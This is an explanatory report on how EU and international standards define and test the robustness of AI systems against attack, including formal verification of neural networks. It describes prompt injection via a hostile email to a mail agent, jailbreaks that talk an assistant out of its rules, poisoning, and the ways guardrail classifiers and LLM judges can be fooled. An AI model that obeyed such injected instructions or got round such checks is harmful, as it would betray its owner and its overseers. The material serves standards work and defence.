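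Clause 10 covers the five kinds of attack that Article 15 lists: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, it includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. CEN-CENELEC define "control" as limiting or managing the consequences of an attack over time. To protect an automatic essay marker from data poisoning, for example, the provider could vet the sources of the training essays and screen the essays for odd patterns. If it found poisoned data, it might respond by taking the marker offline and resolve the problem by retraining it on clean data. As a control, it could have teachers re-mark a sample of essays, which limits the damage from undetected poisoning.

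The clause covers generative AI last, under its own heading, and does not divide the measures there into five kinds. This part is roughly a page long, compared with about eleven pages for the other attacks. That is surprisingly little, since two of the four cases, the assistant talked out of its rules and the hostile email, belong under this heading.

Article 15 left open whether it covers prompt injection, but the definitions include it. They cover both the indirect form, used in the hostile email, and the direct form, in which an attacker gives the system instructions that steer it away from its intended use, as in a jailbreak.

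Other definitions create new difficulties. An adversarial example needs a "small perturbation", and black and white stickers on a stop sign may not count as small. The draft's term "model evasion" has no such limit, so it probably covers the stickers. Data poisoning includes poisoning data that a system retrieves while in use. A hostile message that an agent finds while searching its owner's old mail is therefore both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and a provider could look for its protections under either heading. The draft defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", while its introduction repeats the Act's phrase "unauthorized third parties". An applicant who talks an interviewing assistant into awarding top marks is arguably malicious but may be authorised.

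The scope covers organisational as well as technical measures, a point Nolte and colleagues had found unclear in the Act. It excludes conventional cybersecurity, so other standards deal with problems such as a stolen mailbox password.

### Testing under clause 11

Clause 11 has headings for four specialised kinds of test. Poisoning resistance testing concerns corrupted training data, and adversarial testing concerns hostile inputs. Confidentiality testing checks whether an attacker can extract secrets such as training data or the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The fourth kind covers exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another heading covers composite and red-team testing. A red team is a group of people who play the attacker, usually against the whole system. The heading on life cycle triggers concerns when testing is due.

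In adversarial testing, the provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and states its assumptions about what the attacker knows. Stating these assumptions is an improvement on Article 15, which does not mention them.

The final heading is "Acceptance criteria", the conditions under which a system passes. According to the scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. However, the text on acceptance criteria shares a single page with two other testing clauses and the start of the documentation clause, so it is too short to set thresholds for exam marking, hiring, border control and the other uses. The draft's guiding principles also let a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with an alternative that it justifies in its documentation, and they state that there is no guarantee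 against all possible attacks. The criteria are probably objective in the weaker sense that an assessor can establish whether the provider named an attacker, ran the tests and met the criterion it had set itself.

### When the draft could take effect

The draft standard, prEN 18282, went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, according to its iTeh Standards catalogue entry. The German comment period closed on 15 July. In June the catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the draft as still under development in an overview that also includes the finished EN 18286.

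A second, formal vote normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry went well, and that any comments would then wait for the next version. If this applies to prEN 18282, as it seems to, the first edition will not reflect any objections made in June, such as that a page on generative AI was too little.

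A published standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the standards, so Article 15 will apply on schedule even if there is no cited standard.

### A pass mark for the road-sign classifier

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but a carmaker could use the draft voluntarily, since its first principle allows it for systems that are not high-risk. The carmaker would then need an acceptance criterion for stickers on stop signs, perhaps this one:

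> The test set has 1,000 daylight photos of 50 stop signs, 20 of each, taken from 5 to 30 metres away. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights covers up to 10% of each sign with stickers, choosing the pattern with 10,000 steps of computer search. The classifier passes if it labels at least 95% of the photos correctly.

Each part of this is a decision, even though it looks precise. The freely available part of the draft gives no figure for any of these decisions, and a carmaker could defend an easier choice for most of them.

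| Decision | In this criterion | An easier alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Any wrong label | Only a label that shows a speed limit |
| What the tester examines | The classifier alone | The symbol on the dashboard |
| How large the attack is | Stickers on up to 10% of the sign | Stickers on up to 2% |
| What the attacker knows | The classifier's weights | Only similar public models |
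| How hard the attacker tries | 10,000 search steps | 100 search steps |
| Where the photos come from | Daylight, 5 to 30 metres | Daylight, 5 to 10 metres, straight on |
| How the tester counts | Share of photos read correctly | Share of signs read correctly at least once |
| The pass mark | 95% | 80% |
| When to repeat the test | After every change to the weights | Once a year |

The attacker's knowledge may matter most. Wang and colleagues designed stickers using public models, and the stickers mostly failed against commercial cars. A carmaker that assumes an attacker with no better knowledge could therefore pass the check without improving its classifier.

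The counting method is easier to overlook, but it can change what the result means. Suppose the classifier misreads 40 of the 1,000 photos, so it scores 96% and passes. If the errors are spread over 40 signs, one photo each, a car that stores the first correct reading will recognise every sign. But the errors could also be all 20 photos of each of two signs. The car would then miss both signs completely, and an attacker needs only one such sign.

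The 95% figure is a round number without much justification. To justify it, the carmaker would have to estimate how often people will put computed stickers on signs, how often drivers will notice the error, and how much harm follows when they don't. Engineers can study the last two, but the first depends on what attackers decide to do, and past accident records contain almost nothing about that.

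An independent assessor could reject a criterion that assumes an unrealistically weak attacker, on the grounds that it falls short of the state of the art. Under internal control, the company that wrote the criterion also decides whether it is good enough.

### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a third European standards body, took a broader and less detailed approach. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. Unlike prEN 18282, it is finished and free to read, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it.

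Each principle contains numbered provisions. In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. In the table, a provision counts as required if it contains at least one "shall".

| Principle | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Design for security | 8 | 1 |
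| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Inform and support users | 4 | 1 |
| 11. Maintain updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
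| 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 23 |

Only the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain more recommendations than requirements. Testing and monitoring are the two that would reveal whether a system resists attack.

Principle 9 requires developers to test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and requires organisations that deploy a system to test it beforehand. It only recommends using independent testers, sharing the findings, and checking that outputs don't let people reverse-engineer the model or its training data or give users unintended influence over the system. A developer might therefore satisfy the testing requirement by having its own staff try ten old jailbreak prompts and record that all ten worked, even if it then released the assistant anyway. Principle 12 has a similar gap, since it requires operators to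 log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs.

ETSI's most ambitious provision is under Principle 2, where developers and operators "shall ensure" that systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. The provision doesn't specify the attacker, the type of attack or an acceptable success rate, so it restates the legal duty without helping an assessor check it. ETSI also concedes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

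Other provisions are pass-or-fail checks, each of which an assessor can complete in an afternoon. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a file, for the model components they share, so that recipients can detect any alteration. They must document where public training data came from, because people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. An agent must have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, so a mail-reading agent might be able to read messages but not forward them. This permission rule may protect the agent's owner better than much of the testing would, because it limits the damage from a successful injection.

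ETSI refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate systems against the provisions. ETSI lists it among the references not required for conformance, so an organisation can claim to meet the standard without using the document's methods.

### Continuous auditing

A one-time assessment can become outdated as soon as a developer updates the model. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes an automated alternative that repeats the assessment throughout a system's life. An organisation first collects the laws and standards that apply to the system and translates them into metrics with thresholds that software can read. The software then gathers evidence such as logs and test results, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. A scheduled review, a system update or a detected security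 anomaly can start a new cycle.

The results can support a self-assessment, an outside assessment or a certificate. ETSI calls the most automated form a "living certificate". A certification body's computers read the evidence through a secure connection and could renew or revoke the certificate based on it. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for assessing it correctly.

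The method explicitly assumes that people can interpret standards consistently and turn them into measurable metrics for any type of AI system, which is the hard part. The party under audit, usually the provider, leads this work. Interested parties are meant to review and approve the result, which is a useful check, but someone still has to arrive at a number like the 95% for the stop signs.

Continuous auditing is also better at detecting accidental problems than attacks. One of ETSI's two worked examples monitors a demand-forecasting system for changes in its data, and repeated measurement works well for that. Rerunning a fixed set of jailbreak prompts every night reveals much less. Automation makes retesting easy, but people or separate attack software still have to find new attacks.

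### Process and thresholds

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) are among the papers that criticize such texts for prescribing a process but leaving the thresholds open. The stop-sign example supports this criticism. One carmaker could adopt the criterion above and another could choose every easier alternative, yet both would name an attacker, document a test and pass it. A buyer who learned only that both cars conformed to the standard could not tell which one had met the stricter criterion.

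The usual reply is that each sector should set its own thresholds. A standard that covers essay markers, border control and medical imaging cannot sensibly set one threshold for all of them, because a 5% failure rate under attack might be tolerable for an essay marker whose results teachers review but disastrous for a device that doses insulin. A fixed threshold would also become outdated as attacks improve, and providers would tune their systems to the official test.

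This reply works for sectors that have someone to set the threshold. Medical devices have specialised regulators, standards and notified bodies. Hiring software has no comparable safety regime, and its providers assess themselves under Article 43. If the general standard leaves the threshold to a sector with nobody to set it, the provider sets it by default.

Even without universal pass marks, a standard could specify much more than the draft appears to. For each type of system, it could set the weakest attacker that providers may test against, such as one who knows the weights and has a stated computing budget, and require providers to publish the failure rate. Buyers could then compare products, and a regulator could later use real figures to set a pass mark. The sector would still make the hardest judgement, which is what failure rate to accept, but providers could no longer choose a weak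 attacker for their tests.

Whoever sets such terms decides what harm is acceptable, so it matters who sits on the committees. According to a European Ombudsman document, an organisation that complained to the Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency in the bodies that write the standards.

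### How aviation does it

Civil aviation has both its own threshold and a regulator that checks whether designs meet it. The AI Act applies its requirements to aircraft mainly through aviation law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs itself. Its guidance for large aeroplanes puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition at about one in a billion per flight hour.

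Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Manufacturers therefore also rely on evidence about how they designed and verified their software. DO-333, an industry document from 2011, explains how mathematical proofs can replace some of the tests for conventional software.

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined whether proofs could play a similar part for neural networks in *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023). Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from measurements of its condition. They considered properties that an engineer can write down exactly. A small change in the measurements should change the estimate only slightly, and the estimated life should not go up if the signs of wear increase. A proof of either property covers every input in a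 stated range, including those no tester would have thought to try.

EASA has since moved towards rules. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), which is not binding, covers systems that assist people and those that work with them as a team. It contains objectives for verifying that a trained model is stable and robust, and discusses formal methods as a way to meet them. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which includes detailed specifications and "acceptable means of compliance". These means work somewhat like a harmonised standard, in that they give applicants an accepted way to show compliance. Applicants who prefer another method have to convince the regulator that it is as good.

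The bearing network had to tolerate noise and wear rather than attacks, but a proof over a range of inputs also covers any input in that range that an attacker chooses. The method is harder to apply to the road sign because, while engineers can express "more wear, less life" in numbers, nobody has a formula for whether the pixels of a photo show a stop sign. The nearest substitute is to require that the classifier's label stay the same when the pixels change by no more than a given amount.

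## Robustness as a mathematical property

The requirement that a label survive small changes to the pixels is an example of local robustness, the property that researchers most often try to prove about neural networks. A model f is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same output for every input in a set S(x), which contains all the permitted altered versions of x:

> f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

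Sometimes more than one output is acceptable. For example, a car could respond to a damaged stop sign by recognising it, or by reporting an unreadable sign and slowing down. The requirement is then that f(x′) belong to a set of acceptable outputs, A(x). Someone has to define these sets precisely enough for a computer to check what is in them.

Local robustness requires a model's label to stay the same but not to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "stop sign" is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly throughout S(x).

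### A ball around an image

The usual choice for S(x) is a ball, which contains every input within some distance ε (epsilon) of x. The distance comes from a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the maximum norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each pixel may become up to 8 steps lighter or darker, independently of the others. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit as its example of a simple threat model.

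Most people would not notice such a change, but for a greyscale image of 784 pixels the ball contains up to 17<sup>784</sup> images, or about 10<sup>965</sup>. The property fails if the classifier gets any one of them wrong.

Other norms allow different kinds of changes. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change. A third measure, ℓ<sub>0</sub>, counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

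### Why global robustness is harder to state

A proof of local robustness at one photo of a stop sign does not guarantee robustness at any other photo. A buyer would want global robustness, which is a guarantee over all possible inputs.

Only a classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies the most obvious definition of robustness, which is that no small change ever alters the label of any image. Suppose a small change is one that moves each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. Then 32 small changes can turn any image into any other image of the same size, because no pixel has to move by more than 255 steps. If none of those changes alters the label, the first and last images must have the same label, even if one shows a stop sign and the other a 50 km/h sign.

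A useful global property therefore has to follow from what the inputs mean. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, mentions air traffic collision avoidance. Its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer could require that the network never order a turn when the other aircraft is far away and receding. The rule for EASA's bearing network, that more wear must not mean a longer life, is another global property of this kind. A single pixel has no such meaning, and nobody can list the brightness values that make up a valid stop sign.

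### The international standard on formal methods

ISO/IEC describe formal verification in three steps. The developer builds a mathematical model of all the system's possible behaviours, states a requirement mathematically, and then checks the model against the requirement.

The requirement applies over a domain, a set of possible inputs that the developer describes through attributes. For a face detector, the attributes might be that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible. If an attacker covers 40% of the face, the image falls outside the domain and a proof no longer applies to it. A domain is bounded if it contains a finite number of inputs, as with colour images of a fixed size. English sentences form a bounded domain only if the developer sets a maximum length.

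ISO/IEC define four properties that a developer can check over a domain:

| Property | What the developer asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same as the input varies? | Does a photo of a car keep its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary as the input varies? | Can a 1% error in a wear measurement shift the estimated life of a bearing by more than 2%? |
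| Relevance | Which parts of the input affect the output most? | Does a network recognise vehicles mainly by their wheels? |
| Reachability | Can a system that the network controls end up in certain states? | Can an aircraft that follows the network's advice collide with another? |

Stability over S(x) is local robustness. The developer can check whether it holds on a given domain or look for the largest domain on which it holds. Sensitivity suits networks that output numbers, where some variation is normal and the question is how much. One note in the published standard wrongly describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft described this correctly, so the error looks like an editing mistake.

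Relevance fits awkwardly with the other three because ISO/IEC accept that two networks can have very different relevance results and both be acceptable, and they suggest that experts who disagree could vote. Reachability is the most ambitious of the four because it covers many steps in sequence, but it requires a model of the network's surroundings as well as of the network.

A check can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A proof means that no input in the domain violates the requirement. A counterexample is an input that does, and the developer can run it to see the failure. A result is inconclusive when the method finds neither, often because it ran out of time. This does not count as even a weak pass, because the network may violate the requirement on inputs that the method could not rule out.

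### The draft on statistical methods

Part 3 of the same series, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft, covers methods that test a sample of inputs instead of proving a property for all of them. These methods can explore a much wider range of inputs and find counterexamples, but they are not sound, meaning a network may pass and still lack the property. An organisation has to set and justify its pass mark before testing starts, and the draft does not prescribe a figure.

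ISO/IEC count adversarial robustness as part of "in-domain robustness", together with noise and rare words, whereas the AI Act treats it as cybersecurity. The last clause of the draft covers measuring adversarial robustness in two sentences. It suggests setting a maximum perturbation and computing how often the network misclassifies samples altered within that limit. The methods it names for altering samples include the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many small steps and moves back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. The clause sets no size for the perturbation and no minimum effort for the search. It also assumes that the output is a class that is either right or wrong, so it is of little use for an assistant that writes free text.

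Voting on the draft at ISO/IEC closed on 28 April 2026. In June, ISO/IEC still listed it as under development.

### What a ball leaves out and what it lets in

A ball of 8 brightness steps leaves out most real attacks. A black sticker on a white letter can change a pixel by 255 steps. Turning a photo by five degrees changes the pixels along every edge, often by a lot, although no driver would be confused. For text, someone must first decide how to measure the distance between a sentence and its rephrasing. A carmaker could therefore have a valid proof of robustness within the ball and still sell a classifier that misreads the stickered stop sign of Eykholt and colleagues.

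Making the ball bigger does not solve this, because a big ball contains images that ought to get a different label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways in which a classifier can fail within a ball:

- In a sensitivity failure, the image still shows the same thing to people, but the classifier changes its answer. This is the usual adversarial example.
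- In an invariance failure, the image now shows something else to people, but the classifier keeps its old answer.

They demonstrated the second failure on handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. Their main target was a classifier mathematically proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into another digit. They mixed edited digits with ordinary ones and showed them to 40 people. For 88% of the hand-edited digits, at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with the viewers on only 12% of them.

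The proof correctly guaranteed that the label would stay the same, and it did, even when the digit in the image changed. A limit of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust on images of both a 3 and a 5.

Training for robustness made invariance failures more common. After the researchers' software changed a few pixels in images of digits, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five networks built to resist attack did so 27% to 58% of the time.

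Choosing a different radius would not fix this. Take a photo of a stop sign, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would turn it into a different sign. Some harmless changes, such as a rotation, are larger than ε*, so any ball large enough to include them also includes the change that makes a different sign.

The remaining option is a better measure of distance, under which every image of a stop sign is closer to every other stop sign than to anything else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original problem. If we had one, we could classify any new photo perfectly by comparing it with one stored example of each sign and choosing the nearest, so we would not need to verify the network.

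These experiments used digits because in 2020 only digit classifiers had strong robustness to large changes. The problem is smaller for photos and small radii, but it remains. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16 steps out of 255 was enough to make a cat look like a shower curtain. Rando and colleagues call robustness in a ball necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. However, it is necessary only if the ball is small enough that every input in it should keep the same label.

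### Writing the property down for the four cases

**The road sign** is the most manageable case. A carmaker can replace the ball with an S(x) that contains every image produced by covering up to 10% of the sign with patches of any colour, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and changing the brightness by up to 30%. The acceptable outputs are "stop" and perhaps "unreadable". A computer can check all of this, but the guarantee would still hold only around the photos the carmaker chose.

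Even here, S(x) can include too much. Suppose somebody covers less than 10% of a 30 km/h sign with black tape, turning the 3 into an 8. The property requires the classifier to output 30, which is arguably right, because the legal limit has not changed. But if the tape is neat enough that the sign looks like a real 80 sign, a classifier whose only input is the sign cannot output 30 and also classify real 80 signs correctly.

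The permitted set for the hostile email contains every version of the same inbox with one message replaced by any text of up to, say, 10,000 characters. This set is easy to define but huge. Restricting the agent's actions works better than requiring the same output, because a summary should change when a message says that a meeting has moved. For example, software can check that the agent sends nothing to an address outside the owner's contacts. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often this clear, so testers can measure success directly.

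The condition covers only part of the problem. If a hostile message causes the agent to leave a rival's offer out of the summary, the agent has sent nothing, and nobody has a formula for a fair summary. Following an instruction in a message can also be correct, for example when the owner has told the agent to do whatever a colleague asks by email.

Retrained weights require a different set of allowed changes, because the attacker changes the model f as well as the input x. Without a limit on those changes, no open-weight model has the property, since an attacker who can overwrite all the weights can turn it into any other model with the same architecture. A developer has to set a budget, such as 1,000 training steps on 10,000 examples, and require acceptable behaviour from every model an attacker could produce within it. Rando and colleagues point out that this attacker is strictly more powerful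 than one who can change only the input, and that the search space often has about a thousand times as many dimensions. The budget can be specified exactly, but acceptable behaviour is as hard to define as it is for an assistant.

**The assistant talked out of its rules** is the hardest case because nobody has an agreed formula for A(x) that separates harmful text from harmless text. S(x) is simple to define. An assistant should not give instructions for a nerve agent in reply to any prompt, so the permitted set is every prompt that fits into the model.

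A mathematical definition of robustness can be exact and still fail to capture the harm it is meant to prevent. If a developer forbids the exact text of a recipe, the model could still paraphrase it. Researchers at first searched replies for fixed phrases, and later asked another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues call the second approach circular. They add that the judge can itself be attacked, and that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. Human non-experts also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into innocent ones whose answers are harmful only when combined.

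People also disagree about which behaviors count as robustness failures. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that some robustness tests treat copyright compliance as a security property. Under those tests, an assistant that recites copyrighted song lyrics fails in the same sense as one that explains how to make a weapon.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that jailbreaks should be easier to define than adversarial images, because a classifier has to label cats and nothing else as "cat", while an assistant only has to avoid certain content in every context. This view is right that S(x) does not have to be a ball, but it does not make it easier to account for the many ways of expressing the same dangerous knowledge.

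### Recent attempts for language models

Researchers have tried to get around the missing formula by changing part of the definition. An older approach keeps the idea of a region around an input. *NLP Verification* (2024) converts a sentence and several rephrasings of it into lists of numbers (embeddings), then draws a geometric shape around them. The shape serves as S(x), but it may contain points that match no rephrasing and leave out points that do match one. The paper calls this mismatch the embedding gap.

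In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to guardrail classifiers, separate models that screen prompts for harmful content. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers they had trained, recorded the list of numbers each classifier computed just before its final step, and drew boxes around these lists. The property required every point in a box to score above the threshold for "harmful". The final step is essentially a weighted sum, so the lowest score in a box is always at one corner, which a short calculation finds exactly.

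Every box configuration had a counterexample. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already scored as low as 0.002, far below the thresholds, and a box that encloses a text the classifier missed cannot pass. The boxes also defined harm poorly. The single box for the largest classifier contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts, while the one for GPT-2 also contained many harmless texts, the same problem as with large balls. Nobody can convert a point in a box back into a prompt, so developers can't use the counterexamples to identify which prompts to fix.

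Other attempts offer a probabilistic guarantee instead of one that covers every input. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters characters in each and combines the model's replies. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. The paper instead makes the weaker assumption that the jailbreak fails with at least a stated probability. This is more realistic, but it is still an assumption about the attack, and an attacker can look for a jailbreak that works even after characters are changed.

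*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for stating properties such as "the response is safe with probability at least 0.99" over a precisely described distribution of prompts. Software draws prompts at random, checks the responses and calculates a range for the true probability. If 1,000 prompts produce no unsafe response, the failure rate is below 0.4% with 95% confidence. In one experiment, Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

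Software can check whether a response reveals a given email address, so the researchers avoided the hardest part of the specification problem by choosing that property. The weakness is in the distribution of prompts, since attackers do not pick theirs at random. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable in so large a space of inputs and that statistical guarantees are the strongest possible for real systems.

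Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, defined a property of the model's whole range of possible replies. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, according to probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. For a prompt x, they define harmful reachability as the total probability of all replies of L tokens that a judge J labels harmful:

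> H(x) = the sum of p(y | x) over every reply y of length L with J(x, y) = 1

Nobody can compute H(x) exactly, because the number of possible replies multiplies by tens of thousands with each token. Kapoor and colleagues follow only the most probable tokens at each step and add up the harmful replies they find. The total is a lower bound on H(x) because it omits the remaining replies.

They tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable token, none of them gave a harmful answer. Even so, the probability of a harmful answer was 0.4% for two of the models and 21% for a third, Mistral 7B. To represent an attacker who tries several prompts, the researchers took the highest probability among those prompts. With 18 known jailbreak templates, it rose to 91% for the two models that had seemed safest and to 78% for Mistral, so the ranking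 without an attacker poorly predicted the ranking with one.

Everything in this definition is exact except J, which is another language model. If two judges disagree about whether a vague recipe is harmful, they give the same model two different values of H(x), and no calculation can show which is right.

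## Proving that a neural network is robust

Once a developer has written a property down exactly, a program called a verifier can try to prove that a network has it. There are too many permitted inputs to test one by one, so the verifier analyzes the network's arithmetic instead.

Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function to the sum. Verification research mostly deals with ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Different inputs usually activate different neurons, which makes the network's lowest value hard to find. If every permitted input activated the same neurons, the network would be a single linear formula, and finding its lowest value would be easy.

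### Exact search

A toy network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is enough to show the main methods:

> h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>), h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>), y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

Suppose y is the network's score for "stop sign" and must stay above 1.7. The original input is x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, which gives y = 2. An attacker may change each input by up to e.

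An exact verifier looks for a counterexample, here a permitted input with y at most 1.7, until it finds one or rules out every possibility. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential early one. The verifier is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. It extends the simplex method, the standard way to solve linear constraints, to networks with ReLU.

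Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for its sum and f for the number it passes on. They should satisfy f = ReLU(b), but the solver lets them disagree for a while and repairs them as it goes. With e = 0.2, a run on the toy network might go like this:

1. The solver starts at x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, so both sums are 1, and sets both f values to 0. Then y = 0, which is below 1.7 as desired, but neither neuron obeys ReLU.
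2. It repairs the first neuron by setting its f to 1. Now y = 1, which is still low enough.
3. Repairing the second neuron in the same way gives y = 2, which is too high, so the solver has to move the inputs.
4. At x<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, both sums and both f values are 0.8, and y = 1.6. Every constraint holds, so (0.8, 0) is a counterexample.

With e = 0.1, x<sub>1</sub> is at least 0.9 and x<sub>2</sub> lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Both sums are then at least 0.8, so both neurons are active for every permitted input. The output becomes (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) = 2x<sub>1</sub>, which is at least 1.8. No counterexample exists, so the requirement is proved.

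If a neuron could be either active or inactive, the solver may have to split the problem and try both cases. With n such neurons there are up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could ignore many of the neurons in practice, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

Mixed-integer solvers, which are general optimisation programs, can do the same job. They represent the choice for each neuron by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear constraints reproduce ReLU exactly:

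> h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The number of cases grows in the same way for these solvers.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and turns five quantities, such as the speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, into advice to turn or stay on course. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

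Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and others never finished. The same networks are now one of the easier tasks in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the prototype networks failed about a quarter of the checks. Flight tests could have gone on for a long time without encountering the inputs that cause these failures.

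*Conv-Reluplex*, a 2026 framework, applies the method to convolutional networks, the type that many image classifiers use.

### Bound propagation

Exact search becomes slow when many neurons can switch between active and inactive. Bound propagation avoids the search by calculating, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value.

The simplest ranges are intervals. With e = 0.1, each sum in the toy network is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the interval method gives y ≥ 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. This bound is below 1.7, so the result is inconclusive even though the requirement holds. The bound is too low because the method treats the neurons separately. The first sum is lowest when x<sub>2</sub> = 0.1 and the second when x<sub>2</sub> = −0.1, and x<sub>2</sub> can't be both at once.

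A better method keeps the bounds as formulas in terms of the inputs. It records that h<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. When it adds them, x<sub>2</sub> cancels, which gives y ≥ 1.8 and proves the requirement without search.

An unstable neuron is active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others, so no single linear formula describes it. The verifier instead encloses ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum can range from l to u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1.

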